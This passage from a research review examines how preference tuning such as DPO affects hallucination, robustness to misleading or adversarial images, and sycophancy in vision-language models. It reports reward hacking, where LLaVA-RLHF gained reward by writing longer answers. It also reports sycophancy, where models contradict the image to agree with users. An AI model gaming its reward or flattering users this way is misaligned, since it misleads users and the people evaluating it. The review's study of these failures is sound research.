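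The benchmarks also measure different skills. MMHal-Bench gives extra credit for informative answers, while most of the other study's tests have short, definite answers. To resolve the disagreement, one could run DPO on the MMPR pairs without images and test the result on NaturalBench. Song and colleagues did not remove the images in any experiment, so we don't know how much of DPO's advantage depended on the images.

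### Making the wrong answers harder

If easy clues in the wording let a model neglect the picture, better rejected answers should help. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, try to write rejected answers that sound plausible but come from the language model's expectations. They first measure how much an answer depends on the image, which they call image information gain:

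$$\text{IIG}(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid I,x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid I_{\text{blank}},x)$$

If "no one is riding" has a probability of 0.4 with the photograph and 0.1 with a blank image, its gain is $\log 4$, or 1.39. An answer that is equally probable either way has a gain of zero. The method uses 10,000 high-gain answers from existing instruction data as the chosen responses, so nobody compares answers here either.

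To produce a rejected answer, the method computes a small pixel change that makes the chosen answer as improbable as possible, then has the VLM answer the question about the altered image. In one example, the question was which historical landmarks are visible. Qwen2-VL named the Colosseum and the Pantheon when given the computed change, but reported only a castle when given random noise, which is a much less useful wrong answer. The altered image is used only to produce the rejected answer, and the training pair contains the original image.

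The full method also trains on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, using verifiable rewards. An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates the parts:

| Training | Object HalBench, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 62.2 |
| Rejected answers from random noise | 12.4 | 61.5 |
| Rejected answers from computed changes | 7.5 | 61.3 |
| Checkable questions only | 9.1 | 63.0 |
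| Computed changes and checkable questions | 6.4 | 64.4 |

Training with the harder rejected answers clearly reduced mentions of absent objects. But used alone, those answers slightly lowered the MM-Vet score, which rose only when training included checkable questions. Image information gain for the chosen answers also increased during training, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues had selected those answers for their high gain, so this is weaker evidence than an increase on new images would be.

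Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, start from a related problem. As training proceeds, many rejected answers become so improbable that they have little left to teach, yet they continue to influence the updates. Their method, cooling-weighted DPO, reduces that influence with a weight on the rejected answer's term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(g_w - w\,g_l)\big), \qquad w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}_l - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

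Here $\bar{\ell}_l$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the rejected answer, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which an answer counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, a plausible wrong answer averaging −1 gets a weight of 0.88, and an obviously wrong one averaging −6 gets 0.05. GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by making small changes to the chosen ones. In an illustration in the paper, the caption's two men playing poker become two women.

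Unlike most of the work above, this study includes a test with unfamiliar objects. NoCaps groups photographs by whether their objects appear in COCO's captions, and the CIDEr score measures how closely a model's caption resembles those written by people. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tuned the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and averaged five runs:

| Version | Familiar objects | Mixed | Unfamiliar objects |
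|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 115.6 | 113.7 | 117.6 |
| SFT | 121.2 | 118.5 | 120.1 |
| DPO | 119.5 | 117.2 | 119.8 |
| Cooling-weighted DPO | 125.6 | 121.3 | 123.7 |

Plain DPO was worse than SFT in every group. Cooling-weighted DPO improved on the untuned model's CIDEr score by 6.1 points for captions of unfamiliar objects, the case with distribution shift, and by 10.0 points for familiar ones. CIDEr scores are higher for captions written like the human ones, so some of both gains may be style.

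The weight contributed only a little. On COCO captions, replacing it with a constant lowered CIDEr by 1.1 points, and leaving out the whole preference stage lowered it by 1.9. CIDEr fell by 5.0 without an earlier SFT stage that trains the model on the right captions while discouraging it from giving wrong ones near-zero probability. The main experiments don't include training without images, so it is unclear how much the harder captions made the model use the images.

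Another way to get the model to use visual information is to train it on questions about several images. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) built preference pairs at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions name the image to examine. Harder ones require comparing named images, for example to judge whether two people are related or to add up shapes. The hardest require the model to find the right image itself, for example to caption the one containing a peacock. The answers come from dataset labels, computed counts and captions by a larger VLM.

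LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on three multi-image benchmarks rose from 43.7% to 46.9% after SFT on the chosen answers and to 49.0% after DPO. Using the rejected answers therefore added about two points beyond SFT. Newer models gained less from DPO than LLaVA's 5.3 points, with gains of 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.8 for Qwen3-VL-2B. Single-image results barely changed. LLaVA's POPE score went from 85.9% to 85.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 83.1% to 83.6%.

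The search questions may require less use of the images than they seem to. A caption that mentions a peacock is the obvious match for a request about a peacock, whatever the images show, and the rejected captions are often general summaries of the whole set. On 500 new search questions with three to five images each, the tuned LLaVA was right 31% of the time. Guessing would get about 26% if the three set sizes were equally common. The family questions are better designed to require the images, because their chosen and rejected answers differ only in whether they affirm or deny the relationship.

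Shukla and colleagues also tested models that others had tuned on single-image preferences, so inputs with several images were unfamiliar to these models. Untuned LLaVA-1.5 averaged 43.7% on the multi-image benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for the RLHF model of Sun and colleagues and 26.4% for a model tuned on POVID. The POVID model scored 21.4% on NLVR2, a true-or-false test where guessing gets about half right, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected form. The models differ in more than their preference data, but there is no sign that learning from single-image preferences prepared them for several images.

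Preference pairs can also teach a model to rely on images less. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tests what Qwen2.5-VL-7B does when text and an image give conflicting evidence. Before tuning, the model favoured whichever came last, by about 69 points for text and 68 for images. DPO on 1,834 pairs trained it to prefer the factual answer over one based on misleading visual evidence. The tuned model followed misleading images less often overall. But it favoured the text even more strongly than before when the text came last, and favoured the image only slightly less when the image came last.

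## Do fewer hallucinations mean more robustness?

Developers who tune a VLM on human labels most often report fewer hallucinations as the benefit. Three studies give the best evidence for this, because people supplied the preferences and the researchers tested models before and after tuning. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF, the model from the motorcycle example. Yu and colleagues used their RLHF-V corrections to tune Muffin, a VLM with a 13-billion-parameter language model. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has far more labels than either of the other studies.

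| Study | What annotators did | Amount | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Picked the answer with fewer hallucinations | 10,000 comparisons | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| RLHF-V | Corrected the wrong passages | 1,400 responses | DPO with more weight on corrected words |
| MM-RLHF | Scored and ranked answers from several models | 30,000 questions, over 120,000 pairs | DPO with more weight on clear preferences |

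More than 50 annotators spent two months labeling the MM-RLHF data. If all the answers to a question were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they made a worse one by adding errors.

### What tuning on human labels changed

Sun and colleagues first tried ordinary RLHF, but the model earned high rewards by writing longer answers, a form of reward hacking. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but it hallucinated about as much as before, and its MMHal-Bench rating stayed at 1.8 out of 6. Its accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual skills, fell from 52.1% to 48.9%.

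They then gave the reward model human-written captions of the photographs so that it could detect claims the captions didn't support. They also penalized long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution. With these changes, the vision-language model scored 2.1 on MMHal-Bench, 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 51.4% on MMBench. Reducing hallucination therefore seems to have required the captions and penalties as well as human preferences. A larger version's MMBench score rose from 57.5% before RLHF to 60.1% after.

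MMHal-Bench is a mild test of how models handle unfamiliar images. Its photographs come from OpenImages rather than COCO, the main source of LLaVA's training images, but they show the same broad categories of objects.

Yu and colleagues wanted training to concentrate on the words that annotators had corrected. Their version of DPO computes an answer's log-probability as a weighted average over its tokens, the word pieces a model writes one at a time:

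$$\log \pi(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{n_u + \gamma n_c}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it, $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens, and $\gamma$ is 5. In an answer with 50 unchanged and 10 corrected tokens, the corrected ones get half the total weight instead of a sixth.

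After tuning, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People who checked 146 answers for every kind of hallucination found a smaller change, from 109 faulty answers to 81. Besides training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues had fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions with short human-written answers, and this alone brought the number down to 95, half of the improvement. Plain DPO on the corrections gave 84, so the special weighting accounted for only three fewer faulty answers.

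MM-RLHF covers many more kinds of question, including charts, mathematics and video. Its version of DPO changes $\beta$ from pair to pair:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the two answers' scores from a reward model trained on the same human labels, and $w$ and $k$ are settings. With $w = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, for example, $\beta$ is 43% larger for a gap of 2 than for a gap of zero. At the start of training, the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\beta$, so pairs with clearer preferences have more influence.

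LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained most in safety. In a test with dangerous images, its share of unsafe answers fell from 80.1% to 24.2%. Outside safety, it gained most where a judge compared or graded conversational answers. Its win rate on WildVision rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its average MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5% (37 of 96). GPT-4o graded both WildVision and MMHal-Bench and had also written some of the answers in the preference data, so it may have favoured a model that had learned its style. On tests with object labels, the model improved only slightly. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 44.0% to 41.7%, and POPE accuracy rose by at most one point.

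The model got slightly worse on pictures that the preference data covered poorly. Accuracy on MME-RealWorld's high-resolution scenes fell from 48.4% to 47.0% in English and from 54.0% to 53.4% in Chinese, and accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 66.4% to 65.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few high-resolution images. The dataset also had no questions designed around several images, and the model gained 0.3 and 1.3 points on two multi-image tests. They call this improvement significant, which seems too strong for gains this small. Results on adversarial images were mixed, even though the training data included 500 of them.

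### Fewer hallucinations from naming fewer objects

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving out objects it might get wrong, even if its visual recognition hasn't improved. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured this in four publicly available models, all preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the comparison with the untuned model is fair. None learned from human choices. RLAIF-V used feedback from other open models, CHAIR-DPO used CHAIR scores, CSR used its own scores combined with CLIP's, and HA-DPO used rejected answers with added hallucinations.

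The models described 500 COCO photographs. Recall here measures coverage of the labelled objects.

| Model | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ (%) | Recall (%) | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | 2.8 |

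Every tuned model hallucinated less and named fewer real objects. No tuned model had a significantly better F1 score.

To find out how much of the improvement needed training at all, Lee made the untuned model stop earlier. At each step a VLM can either continue or end its caption, and Lee raised the score for ending until the untuned model's recall matched a tuned model's. The share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

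$$s = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{stopped}}}{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $H$ is the hallucination rate. For RLAIF-V, the untuned model's rate fell from 14.39% to 7.64% when it stopped early, compared with 3.39% for the tuned model, so $s$ is 61%. It was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. A second set of COCO photographs gave 58% to 74% for the same three models. HA-DPO had improved too little for a reliable estimate.

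Controlling only for caption length can make lower coverage look like better vision. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the untuned model's but named a third fewer kinds of object. When Lee matched word counts instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the three models' improvement.

Stopping too soon does not fully explain the tuned models' lost recall, either. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of it, because at least 94% of the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The untuned model's captions of the same pictures named about half of the objects that the tuned models still missed.

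This caution is partly useful, because the tuned models tended to drop the untuned model's less reliable claims. On the second set of photographs, about 40% of the objects that only the untuned model named were really there, compared with 73% of all the objects it named. RLAIF-V also seems to have learned more than caution, since at equal recall it still hallucinated less than the untuned model. On AMBER, where its coverage fell by only 1.8 points, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement.

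Lee found a similar pattern in yes/no questions. RLAIF-V's accuracy on POPE was 3.4 to 5.6 points below the untuned model's. When Lee made the untuned model answer yes as rarely as each tuned model did, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of that tuned model's.

It is less clear whether human labels have the same effect. RLHF-V's main results include no measure of object coverage. Its answers to MMHal-Bench became more informative by GPT-4's rating, which is evidence against the model simply saying less, but its score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. Measuring Muffin's object coverage before and after training on the corrections would answer this question for RLHF-V.

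### What tests on ordinary photographs leave open

Like POPE, most of these hallucination tests are weak tests of distribution shift because they use COCO photographs or similar everyday scenes. A lower hallucination rate on them is mainly evidence about ordinary accuracy, $A_0$. The model may also do better on X-rays, sketches or damaged pictures, but these tests don't measure that.

Researchers can at least use ordinary photographs to test whether a typical scene misleads a model. Yu and colleagues measured how often models hallucinated objects common in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms or streets, both in photographs of the matching scene and in all photographs. Averaged over the four scenes, RLHF-V's rate rose from 3.9% across all photographs to 5.6% in the matching scene, LLaVA-1.5's from 21.8% to 31.0%, and GPT-4V's from 5.7% to 10.8%. Yu and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V is more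 robust than GPT-4V to this kind of error.

RLHF-V's hallucination rate rose less than LLaVA-1.5's in absolute terms, but it started lower, and the scenes raised both rates by just over 40% in relative terms. A model that named fewer objects everywhere would show the same pattern. The comparison also leaves out untuned Muffin, so it can't show what the human corrections changed.

A lower hallucination rate also doesn't reliably come with better vision on other tasks. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied six methods that reduce hallucination while a model generates text, without preference tuning. Across the methods they ran on LLaVA-NeXT, lower hallucination went with lower object recall (a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR). On MMStar, whose questions are meant to be unanswerable without the picture, fine-grained perception improved by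 more than one point in only two of 18 combinations of method and model. Lee found no significant change on MMStar for any of the four preference-tuned models.

The learned caution helps on unfamiliar pictures to the extent that the model is still less confident when it is likely to be wrong. With an odd photograph, it may rightly leave out objects it is unsure about, but this habit won't prevent errors it makes with high confidence.

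### Nine versions of DPO on medical images

Medical images are one way to check whether these methods work beyond everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied nine versions of DPO to LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They used five datasets: three with questions about scans or tissue slides, one with captions for various medical images, and one with chest X-ray reports.

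No clinician supplied the preferences. The chosen answers were mostly reference answers from the models' own training data. The rejected answers were either reference answers with errors added by GPT-4o or the model's descriptions of a damaged version of the image. One method had the model write 20 answers and ranked them by how many words and phrases they shared with the reference. Some methods also compared images, as mDPO does.

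Both models had already been trained on medical images, and the preference pairs were medical too. So the study tests whether the methods work in another field, rather than whether a tuned model can handle images unlike its training data.

All nine DPO methods raised accuracy on the questions, but so did SFT on the same 10,000 instructions. SFT raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, and three DPO methods did better, reaching 42.0% at most. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT raised accuracy from 49.1% to 51.9%, and four DPO methods did better, reaching 53.2% at most. Only plain DPO with rejected answers from GPT-4o beat SFT on both models.

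Results were even less consistent for longer answers. The same method raised the share of reference statements that LLaVA-Med conveyed from 9.1% to 12.2% in captions, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.0% in X-ray reports. Another method, which contrasted each image with a noisy copy, cut the share of reference statements that captions contradicted from 19.6% to 9.4%, but also cut the share they conveyed from 9.1% to 8.2%.

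Two experts then examined 40 captions from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med, looking for misreadings of the image:

| Version | No error | Minor error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4 | 3 | 33 |
| SFT | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| DPO, rejected answers from GPT-4o | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| MMedPO, a medical method | 6 | 7 | 27 |

This is the strongest result for DPO in the study, since SFT didn't reduce severe errors at all. A severe error was one that could compromise a diagnosis, so turning some of them into minor errors is useful. But 32 of the 40 captions still misread the image after DPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO improves alignment and reduces severe hallucinations but gives inconsistent gains over SFT.

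Kim and colleagues got a better result by building pairs around common mistakes. GPT-4o changed one detail of a correct answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone the same. Accuracy on the medical questions rose to 45.5% with plain DPO and 45.6% with a loss that compared images instead, so the choice of pairs evidently mattered more than the choice of loss. But they don't report SFT on these new examples, so some of the gain may come from more relevant chosen answers.

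### Siding with the user against the image

A model can also describe a picture correctly and then change its answer when the user disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, and ordinary hallucination tests rarely check for it. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs, defines it as text that contradicts the visual evidence to agree with the user. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), which tests video models, includes questions where the user suggests an answer and others where the user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer.

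The problem appears to be common. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, MM-SY, VLMs often agreed with the user even when the image contradicted them, especially when the user sounded assertive. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites high rates of it in medical VLMs.

Preference tuning could make this worse if annotators like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. As with other errors in a reward model, a small bias can have a large effect. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and answers that side with a mistaken user score 0.1 higher than the others, their share can rise from 20% to 40%.

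Preference tuning can also reduce sycophancy, as MM-SY showed in VLMs using DPO as well as SFT. But before-and-after figures for general preference tuning of VLMs are hard to find, so the best evidence on its usual effect comes from text models, and that evidence is mixed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three families of text models through training. Preference tuning made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure, but raised OLMo 3's rate of doing so by 3.3 points, from about 60%. On another measure of sycophancy, DPO added 7.2 points for Tülu 3 and 2.2 for OLMo 3. A later stage with verifiable rewards added 11.7 points for OLMo 3, so checking answers automatically did not prevent sycophancy from rising.

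*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes more of the sycophancy to DPO. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a stronger model had written the chosen answer and a weaker one the rejected answer. Experiments with 15 such pairs of models suggest why: the more sycophantic the writer of the chosen answers was compared with the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the tuned model became. Tülu 3 also became significantly more sycophantic when the researchers retrained it on strong-and-weak pairs instead of its original pairs, which a GPT model had judged.

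The two papers measure different behaviours, which may explain much of the disagreement about OLMo 3. If the second result also holds for VLMs, a model could learn to side with the user from preference pairs in which the user is never wrong. VLFeedback often ranks GPT-4V's answers above those of weaker models, so it could pass on GPT-4V's sycophancy in this way, although that is a guess.

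## Does preference tuning protect against misleading or adversarial images?

An image can mislead a VLM through words written on an object or tiny computed changes to the pixels. Two studies use preference losses to address this problem, and both report large gains. But the chosen answers were correct labels in one study and the model's own descriptions of unaltered images in the other, so neither study used human preferences.

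### How the update moves CLIP's embedding

Afzali and colleagues added the name of a wrong category to each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In the earlier example of a dog with "cat" written across it, "dog" is the chosen caption and "cat" is the rejected one.

With $\mathbf{v}_\theta(I)$ for the image's embedding and $\mathbf{t}(y)$ for a caption's, CLIP's answer probabilities over a fixed list of captions are

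$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_\theta(I)\cdot \mathbf{t}(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\mathbf{v}_\theta(I)\cdot \mathbf{t}(y')/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the matching scores turn into probabilities. The DPO loss depends only on $h = g_w - g_l$, the change in the chosen caption's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's. Both captions share the same denominator, so it cancels. With the text encoder frozen, what remains is

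$$h = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\mathbf{v}_\theta(I) - \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{ref}}(I)\big)\cdot\big(\mathbf{t}(y_w) - \mathbf{t}(y_l)\big)$$

The first bracket is how far training has moved the picture's embedding. The second is an arrow from the wrong caption to the right one, and $h$ grows only if the embedding moves along it. Differentiating the loss gives the direction of each update:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_\theta} = \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\mathbf{t}(y_w) - \mathbf{t}(y_l)\big)$$

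The steps towards "dog" and away from "cat" therefore shrink as $h$ grows. All pictures share one encoder, so the update also moves other pictures' embeddings. This could let the training help with objects it never included.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier on correct labels, gives a very similar update:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial \mathbf{v}_\theta} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbf{t}(y_w) - \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid I)\,\mathbf{t}(y)\Big)$$

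If CLIP gives nearly all the probability to "dog" and "cat", the bracket reduces to $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I)\,(\mathbf{t}(y_w) - \mathbf{t}(y_l))$, which has the same direction as DPO's update and differs only in step size. Suppose CLIP starts at 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog". With $\beta = 1$, DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when $h$ reaches 3. At that point, "dog" has risen to 83%, and cross-entropy's factor, which started at 0.80, is still 0.17.

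DPO stops adjusting the model earlier in this example, which may partly explain why preference losses changed CLIP's answers on clean pictures less than cross-entropy did. Afzali and colleagues compared cross-entropy with their methods only on how much these answers changed, not on accuracy, so their experiments can't show that a preference loss protects CLIP better than ordinary training on the same pictures and labels.

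They also tried two variants of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the loss $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$, which pushes $h$ toward a fixed value. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) splits each pair into one desirable and one undesirable caption and trains on each separately instead of comparing them.

### How well CLIP learned to ignore the words

The main test used eight other datasets, including pets, cars, flowers and satellite images, with misleading words added by the same procedure. Three smaller sets contain real typographic attacks. PAINT, the earlier defence closest to plain supervised training, fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic misleading pictures and then blends the new weights with the original ones (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). Defense-Prefix instead leaves CLIP unchanged and inserts a learned token before the category name in each caption.

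The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Eight datasets, words added | Three sets of real attacks | ImageNetV2, clean | ImageNetV2, words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.3 | 46.8 | 54.2 | 33.2 |
| PAINT | 46.3 | 55.0 | – | – |
| Defense-Prefix | 40.6 | 64.5 | – | – |
| DPO | 49.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| IPO | 51.1 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 66.3 | 53.2 | 50.4 |

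This is a real gain in accuracy on misleading pictures, and KTO and DPO lost little accuracy on clean ones. On clean versions of the eight datasets, CLIP averaged 58.7% and PAINT 56.7%. KTO came within 0.8 points of the best earlier defence, so it lost less than 3 points compared with CLIP. IPO lost more on ImageNetV2, where its accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

The lead over earlier defences is less impressive. Nearly half of KTO's 5.4-point advantage comes from the satellite images, and the advantage averages 3.4 points on the other seven datasets. On the real attacks, the three preference losses beat Defense-Prefix by only 0.9 to 3.0 points, and two of the real-attack test sets have fewer than 200 pictures each. Afzali and colleagues took the earlier defences' results from another paper without retraining those defences on their own data, and they used one random seed throughout.

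The protection carries over to unfamiliar objects. Training CLIP with KTO on food photographs raised its accuracy on scenes with misleading words from 35.3% to 60.2%, and on clean scenes from 61.0% to 62.4%. CLIP seems to have learned to ignore writing in general. But the training photographs also had misleading words added, so the test changed what the pictures showed but kept the same kind of attack.

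Ignoring writing also has a price. In another experiment, Afzali and colleagues trained only a matrix $W$ that transforms both embeddings. They factored it as $W = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ holds the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and raised those amounts to a power $t$:

$$W_t = U\Sigma^t V^T$$

The matching scores are those of the original CLIP at $t = 0$ and of the tuned version at $t = 1$. As $t$ rose, CLIP became better at naming the object and worse at naming the word written in the image. This helps someone sorting photographs of dogs but hurts someone who needs to read road signs.

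The same method also teaches CLIP things that are false. For pictures of people at work, Afzali and colleagues marked the caption with the wrong gender as preferred, and the tuned model then called a working man a woman. They did this deliberately, because setting $t$ between the original and the reversed model balanced CLIP's predictions between men and women. This also shows that a preference loss teaches a model to favor whichever captions are marked as preferred. The typographic training made CLIP more accurate because its preferred captions were true.

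Several newer defences can make CLIP much harder to mislead without preference tuning. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the parts of the image encoder that respond to writing and suppresses them while the model runs. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports higher object accuracy for all five CLIP models it tested, with a loss of less than 1% in ordinary accuracy. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reran several defences on five CLIP models and four sets of misleading pictures. The adaptive versions of its own method came within a few points of the fixed ones on these sets and lost less accuracy on clean pictures.

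### Adversarial pictures and the AdPO method

Adversarial training is the usual defence against computed pixel changes. An algorithm looks for a small change that moves the picture's embedding away from that of its correct caption, and the encoder learns to move it back, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes. Researchers usually let each colour value change by only a few steps on its 0-to-255 scale.

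This defence can reduce accuracy on clean pictures. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, CLIP got 85.1% of the clean pictures right and none of the attacked ones. TeCoA, which trains the encoder with category labels, raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 11.8% but lowered it on clean ones to 65.2%. FARE, which needs no labels and keeps each attacked picture's embedding close to the clean one's, got 5.5% of attacked pictures and 78.5% of clean ones right. The paper's own defence, which adjusts the picture at test time without retraining CLIP, did better than both methods, with 38.1% on attacked pictures and 81.3% on clean ones.

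Afzali and colleagues also tested their preference method on CIFAR-10, using training pictures from the same dataset. Accuracy was 62.9% with changes of up to two steps and 21.9% with up to four, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed above 97%. They did not compare the method with another defence. All four accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/256, and the batch size was 256, so the test may have used only 256 pictures.

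*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller defence for generative VLMs. For each ImageNet picture, the model describes both the clean version $I$ and an attacked version $\tilde{I}$. Its description of the clean version is the chosen answer $y_w$, and its description of the attacked version is the rejected answer $y_l$. In one example, the photograph shows a tray with a sandwich and fries, but an undefended LLaVA describes the attacked version as a man riding a skateboard. Nobody checks whether the chosen description is correct, so the training rewards consistency with the model's own description of the clean picture.

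The preference loss is a modified form of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid \tilde{I},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid \tilde{I},x)}\right)$$

It makes "a sandwich and fries" more probable for the clean picture and "a man on a skateboard" less probable for the attacked one. Nothing in it makes "a sandwich and fries" more probable for the attacked picture, so the model could satisfy it by switching to some other wrong answer. (The two answers also belong to different images, so the term $Z$ no longer cancels as it does in ordinary DPO.)

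Liu, Gui and colleagues write that this loss alone "does not significantly enhance adversarial robustness", and connect the weakness to DPO's tendency to neglect the image. They therefore add a loss that trains the model to give the clean description when it sees the attacked picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_w^{t} \mid \tilde{I}, x, y_w^{<t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_A$$

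Here $y_w^t$ is the $t$-th token of the description, and $\lambda$ is normally 1. $\mathcal{L}_A$ contains no rejected answer, so it is SFT on attacked images.

To save computing power, they trained with TinyLLaVA, whose language model has only 450 million parameters, and updated just the CLIP image encoder. They then put that encoder into two larger VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B. The table shows LLaVA's results on 500 pictures per dataset, with encoders trained and attacked at up to four steps. It gives CIDEr scores for captions and percent accuracy for VQAv2. TGA is another method that uses category labels.

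| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| TGA | 100.2 | 41.8 | 63.1 | 31.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| AdPO | 109.2 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 32.4 |

AdPO kept more of CLIP's clean performance than the other defences and wrote clearly better captions for attacked pictures. On questions about attacked pictures, the four defences were within two points of each other, which is about the standard error for 500 pictures. AdPO trains on descriptions, so a bigger gain in captioning is to be expected. Its encoder lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, from 37.1% to 30.0%.

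The encoder also transferred well to OpenFlamingo. It raised the model's COCO score under attack from 1.1 to 25.9, while FARE raised it to 22.8. Liu, Gui and colleagues say that training with larger pixel changes gives stronger robustness. That was mostly true for LLaVA, but in OpenFlamingo the encoder trained with pixel changes of up to two steps did better in all eight tests under attack.

### Which loss deserves the credit?

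The form of the losses suggests that $\mathcal{L}_A$ provides most of the protection and $\mathcal{L}_P$ mainly preserves performance on clean pictures. The ablation should settle this, but the paper contradicts itself about the effect of $\lambda$. According to the method section, a larger $\lambda$, which gives more weight to SFT on attacked pictures, improves results on those pictures, and a smaller one improves results on clean pictures. The discussion of the ablation states the reverse. The method section's version makes more sense, since $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the only term that rewards the correct description of an attacked picture.

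Changing the preference loss also made little difference. On VQAv2, accuracy under attack was 32.4% with DPO, 32.6% with IPO, 32.0% with KTO and 30.7% with SimPO, which drops the reference model. This fits the idea that the protection comes mostly from $\mathcal{L}_A$, which stayed the same in all these runs.

A useful control would keep $\mathcal{L}_A$ but replace $\mathcal{L}_P$ with plain SFT on the clean images. If that model did as well as AdPO, the rejected answers would not have helped. Without this comparison, AdPO shows that a good defence can include a preference loss, but not that it needs one.

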